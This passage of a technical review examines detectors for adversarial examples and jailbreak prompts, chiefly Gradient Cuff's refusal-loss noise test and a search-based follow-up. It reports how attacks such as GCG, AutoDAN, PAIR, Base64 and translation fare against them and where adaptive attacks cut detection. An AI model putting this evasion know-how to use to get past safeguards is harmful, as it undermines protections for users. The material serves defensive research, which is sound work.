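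The check can expose an implausible claim, but a detector can also pass it and still fail. *The Odds are Odd* implied 66% accuracy at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, well below the 79% that classifiers had reached, yet adaptive attacks later cut its detection rate to zero.

### How robust classifiers are now

The check becomes easier to pass as classifiers improve, so it depends on how robust the best current ones are. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the results of 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four strong attacks. The table gives the most robust model in each category. Claiming higher robust accuracy for a detector at the distance in the last column would imply a new record in classification.

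| Images | Size of change | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Matching distance for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8/255 |

Progress on robust accuracy has been slow. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and the record at 8/255 was 71% in early 2024. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 75.0% outside the leaderboard in 2025, using a different type of network, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) states that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision,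 and that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound because someone may yet find a stronger attack.

These figures are enough to repeat some of Tramèr's comparisons. A model's robust accuracy cannot rise as the allowed change grows, so the record at 8/255 is also an upper bound on the records at 10/255 and 13/255.

| Detector's claim | Accuracy it implies at half the distance | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Ceiling from current records |
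|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% | 62.1% |

All four claims would still be records. A fifth implies 96% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which is higher than any model in the leaderboard's L∞ category scores on *unaltered* images. One ImageNet claim, which implies 68% at 1/255, probably no longer stands out, because the current best model must score between 62.1% and 78.8% there, most likely towards the upper end. The leaderboard doesn't cover MNIST or the larger L2 distances, so the other comparisons can't be checked against it.

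The check is therefore a little easier to pass than before, but still demanding. It is stricter if the comparison includes only classifiers trained on the same data as the detector, because the construction uses no extra training data. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million synthetic images as well as CIFAR-10's own.

There may also be a limit to a detector's robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best model. Based on answers from three team members and GPT-4, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. They estimate that people would label about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. The study was small, but it suggests that a detector with 95% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that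 outperforms people at 8/255.

### What this means for sharpness scores

Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with the theorem, because they tested four attacks and the theorem concerns every input within a given distance. A detector could catch every text that these attacks leave near the boundary and still accept confident mistakes elsewhere, so it would not imply a robust classifier.

The theorem applies once someone treats such results as a general guarantee. On AG News, the sharpness detector caught 95% of TextFooler's examples at a false positive rate of 3.9%. Suppose BERT mislabels 6% of unaltered stories, and an operator assumes that the detector does equally well against every attack that changes up to six words. By the theorem's bound, the operator would also have to accept that there is a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 85% against any change of up to three words,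 including changes that no existing attack would choose.

With a sharpness detector, the construction searches near a suspicious input for a point where the loss is flat, and uses the classifier's label at that point. That label could be wrong, because Walter and colleagues found flat regions within 8/255 of ordinary CIFAR-10 images where a classifier is confidently wrong. If the detector's own search also finds the loss flat in those regions, the detector accepts the inputs there. It is then not robust at 8/255, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

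The converse is more encouraging, because its detector rejects an input if a small move can change the label, which is close to what an ideal sharpness detector would do. This rule works if the classifier is already robust, so that clean inputs lie far from any boundary, and the detector can then cover twice the distance that the classifier does. It fails on a classifier like the one in *The Odds are Odd*, where clean images were on average closer to a boundary than PGD examples.

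### What the computing cost leaves open

If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 steps out of 255 in either direction, the second step of the construction has up to 9³⁰⁷² images to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A detector's designer can therefore accept the theorem and reply that a reliable detector implies only a classifier that is too slow to use.

The search doesn't always have to be exhaustive, since a single accepted point is enough. A designer could try an ordinary gradient search and measure how often the resulting label is correct. If the attacker moved the image by at most *e*/2, any accepted point with the wrong label is an adversarial example within *e* of the original that evades the detector, so the search also serves as an adaptive attack.

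Tramèr doubts that unlimited computation would make robust classification much easier. In one artificial task, greater robustness provably requires more training data, however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in extending that robustness to new images. Bartoldson and colleagues' projections support this view for training. They estimate that matching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

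But the construction uses its extra computation after the input arrives, and the evidence that this helps is mixed. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, gave OpenAI's reasoning models more time to think and found that many attacks succeeded less and less often, with important exceptions that included image attacks. According to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, the success rate of one set of adversarial images fell only from 46% to 39%. In their own experiments, longer reasoning did little for an ordinary vision-language model but helped significantly once they had made its image encoder more robust. Extra computation seems to amplify existing robustness more than it creates it, although longer reasoning is very different from searching every nearby image.

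In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss proved under cryptographic assumptions that a defense that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defense that publishes a fixed model. Their proof doesn't show that this happens for photographs or news stories.

The equivalence between detecting and correcting also depends on the task. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) showed that it holds for classification but can fail for generative tasks, where an input can have many acceptable outputs. Under similar assumptions, they constructed a generative task in which a defender can correct the effects of adversarial inputs but can't reliably detect them.

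## The same test applied to jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a language model answer a request it should refuse. As with an adversarial example, the attacker often starts with an input the model handles correctly and changes it until the model's behaviour flips. But a chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes, so it has no predicted label from which to compute a loss. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) computes a loss from the model's refusals instead.

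### A loss based on refusals

Their detector samples *N* answers to the same prompt and counts those that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model refuses prompt *x*, the refusal loss φ and its estimate *f* are

$$\phi(x) = 1 - p(x), \qquad f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

where *Y*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is a refusal and 0 otherwise. If three of ten answers are refusals, the estimated loss is 0.7. The loss is therefore high when the model answers and low when it refuses.

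Refusal loss is a plain probability, not a logarithm like cross-entropy, but it saturates too:

$$\nabla \phi = -p(1-p)\,\nabla \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a prompt the model refuses half the time and about 0.01 for one it refuses 1% of the time. A jailbreak prompt that the model almost always answers can therefore look flat.

The detector looks for stock refusal phrases and does not check whether a reply is harmful, so it counts gibberish as an answer. When Hu and colleagues tested Vicuna without a defense, 77% of attacks succeeded as measured by these phrases, but only 46% did when GPT-4 judged the replies.

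### Random nudges in place of a gradient

Sampling answers and searching them for phrases has no usable derivative, so backpropagation can't supply the gradient. Hu and colleagues estimate it by adding random noise to the prompt's embeddings and counting refusals again:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(e \oplus \mu u_i) - f(e)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Here *e* is the table of token embeddings, each *u*ᵢ is a vector of Gaussian noise, and ⊕ adds the same vector to every token's embedding. The experiments used ten noise vectors (*P* = 10), ten answers per vector, and a scale μ of 0.02.

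This is a very rough estimate of the gradient. Llama 2 and Vicuna, the two main models in the experiments, use 4,096 numbers per token, and ten random directions capture only about 5% of a typical gradient's length. Hu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as *P* and *N* grow, but their bound includes the number of dimensions divided by *P*, so the bound is weak at *P* = 10.

The detector uses only the length of *g*, though, and that has a simple meaning. Noise vectors of this size are about 64 long and almost perpendicular to one another. If the ten terms are averaged, it follows that

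$$\|g(x)\| \approx \frac{64}{\mu\sqrt{P}} \times \text{typical change in } f \approx 1{,}012 \times \text{typical change in } f$$

where "typical" means the root mean square over the ten nudges. The published formula adds the terms up, which would make the length ten times as great, but the published measurements fit an average. For prompts from GCG, the attack by Zou and colleagues that Walter and colleagues also used, the median length on Llama 2 was 1,013. That is the maximum, which means that every nudge switched the model between always refusing and never refusing.

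Gradient Cuff is therefore closer to the noise tests for images than to a search for the worst nudge.

### The two-stage decision

In the first stage, the detector samples ten answers to the unaltered prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. In the second, it slightly perturbs each remaining prompt and rejects the prompt if the length of *g* exceeds a threshold.

The operator needs only harmless prompts and a target false positive rate to set the threshold. Suppose the operator has 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 5%. If the first stage rejects 12 of them, the operator sets the threshold so that the second stage rejects at most 38 more. Hu and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and removed toxic and incomplete ones.

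The resulting thresholds were 429 for Llama 2 and 131 for Vicuna. By the approximation above, noise has to change the refusal rate by about 42 percentage points on Llama 2 for the detector to reject a prompt, but only 13 on Vicuna. Chance alone can produce a change that large on Vicuna. If the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, with or without noise, the refusal rates in two samples of ten answers will still differ by about 18 points (root mean square), so the detector will often reject the prompt. The second stage therefore partly measures how much Vicuna's answers to the same prompt vary between refusing and complying.

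### Detection rates

Hu and colleagues used six methods to turn 100 harmful requests into jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of prompts refused at a target false-alarm rate of 5%, including those that the detector passed but the model refused.

| Attack | Form of the prompt | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | request plus a string of mostly meaningless tokens | 98.8% | 89.2% |
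| AutoDAN | readable text, evolved over many rounds | 84.2% | 49.2% |
| PAIR | rewording by another language model | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TAP | rewording by another language model, with a branching search | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 | request in a text encoding | 80.2% | 100% |
| Translation | request in German, French, Swedish or Chinese | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Average | | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts | | 2.2% | 3.4% |

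Vicuna without a defense refused 23% of the jailbreak prompts. The false positive rates come from only 100 harmless prompts, so they are imprecise.

SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in many copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. It did less well with the same number of queries, averaging 76% on Llama 2 and 41% on Vicuna.

Hu and colleagues also ran the detector without its second stage, the noise test. This comes close to the comparison with confidence that Zheng and colleagues left out. With the first stage alone, refusal rates were 70% on Llama 2 and 30% on Vicuna, so the noise test added 18 and 45 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the full detector rejecting prompts more readily, because the first stage alone rejected only about 1% of harmless prompts. A fairer baseline would reject a prompt after fewer refusals, say two in ten, with the threshold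 set so that it raised as many false alarms as the full detector.

### Why a jailbreak prompt might be unstable

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that jailbreak prompts are fragile because of how attackers find them. An attacker starts with a refused request and revises it, often many times, until the model complies. Working versions are rare and similar prompts mostly fail, so a small change usually makes the model refuse again.

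This resembles Zheng and colleagues' assumption that attackers stop just across a decision boundary, and it has the same weakness, because a prompt doesn't have to come from a search that ends at the first success. If a fluent rewording makes a harmful request look ordinary, the model may confidently answer it and most of its paraphrases, so noise would uncover no nearby refusal. Walter and colleagues' measurements of sharpness during attacks also differed among Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, so the same attack may leave prompts in different positions on different models.

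Encoded and translated requests are another possible exception, since safety training may have covered them poorly. The perfect result for Base64 on Vicuna seems to contradict this, but noise could garble the encoded text, and a reply such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand" would count as a refusal. Testing harmless requests in Base64 would show whether the detector flags only harmful requests or any request the model can't understand once noise is added.

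Harmless prompts can also lie near the border. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking how to make a bomb-shaped cake. In one of their tests, Gradient Cuff caught 90% of GCG prompts. It rejected 5% of ordinary prompts but 12% of harmless prompts with alarming words.

### Searching for the refusal

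Lin and colleagues replace the ten random nudges with a search. Their detector changes the embedding of a single token, usually the last. It tries a few directions that worked on earlier jailbreak prompts, then random strengths, and rejects the prompt if any change makes the model refuse.

Lin and colleagues first mapped the model's behaviour by increasing the noise in very small steps. They always found some noise strength that made the model refuse a jailbreak prompt, but none that made it refuse a harmless one. Very strong noise produced gibberish for both kinds of prompt. They had expected one band of normal answers and one of refusals, but for jailbreak prompts the two alternated as the noise grew. Several borders therefore separate answers from refusals, and the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to where the refusals are.

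On Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, the detector caught between 87% and 100% of successful prompts from four attacks, including GCG and PAIR. It caught only 52% to 68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several strategies to write its prompts. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of the ordinary instructions in each of two sets. Lin and colleagues chose the search directions using 30 prompts from the same five attacks, so results on an unfamiliar attack could be worse.

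Both *Gradient Cuff* and the study by Lin and colleagues also test attackers who adapt to the detector. The results range from almost no loss of protection to a drop in Gradient Cuff's refusal rate from 69% to 36% in one test on Vicuna.

Noise can also defend a model without first detecting which prompts are attacks. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings and combines the results as the model writes its answer. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5, this method lowered AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 60% to 49%, while their own search lowered it to 29%.

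### Results on newer models

Two outside tests differ widely on how well Gradient Cuff works on Llama 3. In one, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran ten attacks on four models and found average AUCs of 65% on Llama 2, 60% on Mistral, 67% on Vicuna and 43% on Llama 3, which is worse than guessing. For prompts that use fluent persuasion, the AUC was 51% on Llama 2 and 44% on Llama 3, but 82% on Mistral, so fluency alone doesn't determine the result.

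Those averages may understate how well the full detector works. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe a decision based only on the gradient norm and don't mention the first stage. If they left that stage out, a prompt that the model refused every time, with or without noise, would score zero and look safe. Their harmless prompts also included many with alarming words, which makes the test harder.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, found that 7.7% of jailbreak prompts got past Gradient Cuff on Llama 3, averaged over six attacks, but they also found high false positive rates on several sets of harmless prompts. A detector that rejects too many prompts will catch most attacks, so the low figure isn't strong evidence that noise separates jailbreak prompts from harmless ones.

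Outsiders can't change the embeddings in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so Lin and colleagues searched on an open model instead. They converted the altered embeddings into the nearest real words and sent the reworded prompts to the target model. If any version produced a refusal, they counted the original as a jailbreak. The table gives the detection rates.

| Target model | Attack | One reworded prompt | Many reworded prompts |
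|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | PAIR | 33% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 18% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 | PAIR | 27% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 22% | 76% |

More rewordings also give a harmless prompt more chances to trigger a refusal, and Lin and colleagues do not report false positive rates for this version. Both target models date from 2025, and there appear to be few tests of noise-based detectors on stronger models.

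### The cost of sampling answers

An image classifier needs one forward pass per noise sample, but a language model has to write at least the start of an answer. Gradient Cuff needs *N*(*P* + 1) answers, or 110 with ten nudges and ten answers per prompt. Hu and colleagues reduced the delay by processing them together. With this batching, answering a prompt on Llama 2 took 0.42 seconds without the detector, and checking and answering it took 11 times as long. On Vicuna, the detector raised peak memory use from 26 to 42 gigabytes.

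Prompts rejected in the first stage need only ten answers, but nearly all harmless prompts go through both stages, so ordinary users wait longest. Lin and colleagues' search has the same drawback, because it stops early only when it finds a refusal. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' test on Llama 3, Gradient Cuff added about 40 seconds per prompt, while the model alone took 0.86 seconds.

If the number of queries is limited, trying more directions helps more than sampling more answers. Hu and colleagues tested both ways of increasing the total from 10 to 40 queries. Adding directions raised the average refusal rate by 13.7 percentage points, while adding answers raised it by 2.6.

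Gradient Cuff also requires access to a model's internals, according to *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defenses by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025). SmoothLLM works through an ordinary text interface, but it still needs many answers from the model.

Several cheaper detectors do without noise:

- *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one forward pass and reports detection rates of 99.8% on Llama 2 and 93.7% on Vicuna. On Llama 2, its false positive rate was below 1%.
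- *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. Its AUC on Llama 2 ranged from 85% to almost 100% for nine kinds of hand-written jailbreak prompt.
- SelfGrader has a model grade how harmful and how harmless a prompt is, and reads the logits of the possible grades. On Llama 3 it let through 2.5% of jailbreak prompts, rejected 1.9% of harmless ones and took 0.77 seconds.

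Judging what a prompt means may work better against fluent attacks than testing its stability, but the evidence is mixed. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard model, which screens prompts for harmful content, cut the success rate of a fluent attack from 74% to 3%. But in Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 18% to 49% of AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts, fewer than their noise search caught on each of the three models. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, caught 65% to 76%, but it also rejected 24% to 38% of ordinary instructions.
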